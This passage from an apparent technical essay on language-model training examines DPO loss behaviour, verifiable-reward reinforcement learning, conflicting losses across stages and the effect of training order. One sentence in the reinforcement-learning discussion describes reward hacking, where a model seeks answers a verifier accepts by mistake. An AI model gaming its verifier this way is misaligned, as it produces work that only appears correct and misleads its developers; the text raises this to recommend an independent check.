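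The DPO loss can fall even as the model becomes less likely to give the preferred response. Suppose m₊ falls from 0 to −0.1 and m₋ from 0 to −0.3. The loss improves from 0.69 to 0.31, but a preferred response of 100 tokens becomes about 22,000 times less likely. The probability of the preferred responses and the quality of newly generated ones are therefore worth monitoring.

The reinforcement-learning stage rewards answers that a program can verify, first on mathematics and precise instructions, then on mathematics alone. For right-or-wrong rewards and fresh samples, Davis and Recht's formula shows which function of the success rate the training increases. The recipe multiplies the verifier's score by ten, but dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that factor. The factor matters only if the training code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before this division.

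The successor model, *Olmo 3* (2025), follows a similar sequence, with an extra stage for long documents before post-training. *WildTrace* (2026) repeats Olmo 3's post-training with four minibatches per update and clipping thresholds of 0.2 and 0.272. If the minibatches are successive steps on one set of samples, the scalar loss for this stage is only approximate.

We can name a scalar for every stage, but the scalar for the reinforcement-learning stage is the least exact. This stage is also the most open to reward hacking, because the model can search for answers that the verifier accepts by mistake. Its checkpoints therefore need a second score that isn't part of the reward.

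### Why the stages need not share a loss

Each stage of training can lower its own loss even if no single function falls throughout all the stages. Let q be the probability that the model answers a question instead of continuing it like a web page. Suppose answers follow 10% of questions in the pretraining data and all of them in the fine-tuning data. Cross-entropy is then lowest at q = 0.1 in pretraining and falls as q approaches 1 in fine-tuning. When q is between 0.1 and 1, pretraining lowers it and fine-tuning raises it, so a function that fell in both stages would have to both increase and decrease with q. With many parameters, the same conflict arises wherever the gradients of the two losses point in opposite directions.

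Alternating the two stages would move q up and down forever. If each stage runs only once, some function, such as the time remaining, may fall along the whole path, but we learn nothing about the model from it.

The order of training can matter even when the losses don't conflict. Suppose two parameters, a and b, start at zero, and the losses are ½(a + b − 2)² and ½(a − 2)². Both losses are zero at (2, 0). Training on the first loss moves the parameters to (1, 1), and training on the second then moves them to (2, 1), where the first loss has risen from 0 to 0.5. In the opposite order, the parameters reach (2, 0) after training on the second loss and stay there. The distance to (2, 0) never increases in either order, so it is a common function for both losses, but it doesn't determine where training ends.

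Each stage in this example moves the parameters to the nearest point on a line. Brown and Young similarly interpret the changes in their agents' hidden variables as repeated projection onto hyperplanes. In their experiments, the order of the stages also has a strong effect when the two goals share a feature. An agent that learns to reach a red cross and then a red ring already values red when the second stage begins, so it learns to value rings less than it otherwise would. Reversing the stages can significantly change its final preferences. Values learned in the first stage can persist even when the features they concern play no part in the second.

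Jose and Stastny's experiment shows that adding an earlier stage to a language model's training can change the effect of a later one, but they didn't reverse the stages. Developers use different orders. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning for OLMo 2 7B, whereas Apertus 1.5 8B has reinforcement learning before DPO and a further alignment stage at the end. These models differ in their data and base training too, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of order. A direct test would start from one base model, run the same two stages in both orders, and compare the resulting models on both losses and on tasks that neither stage covers.
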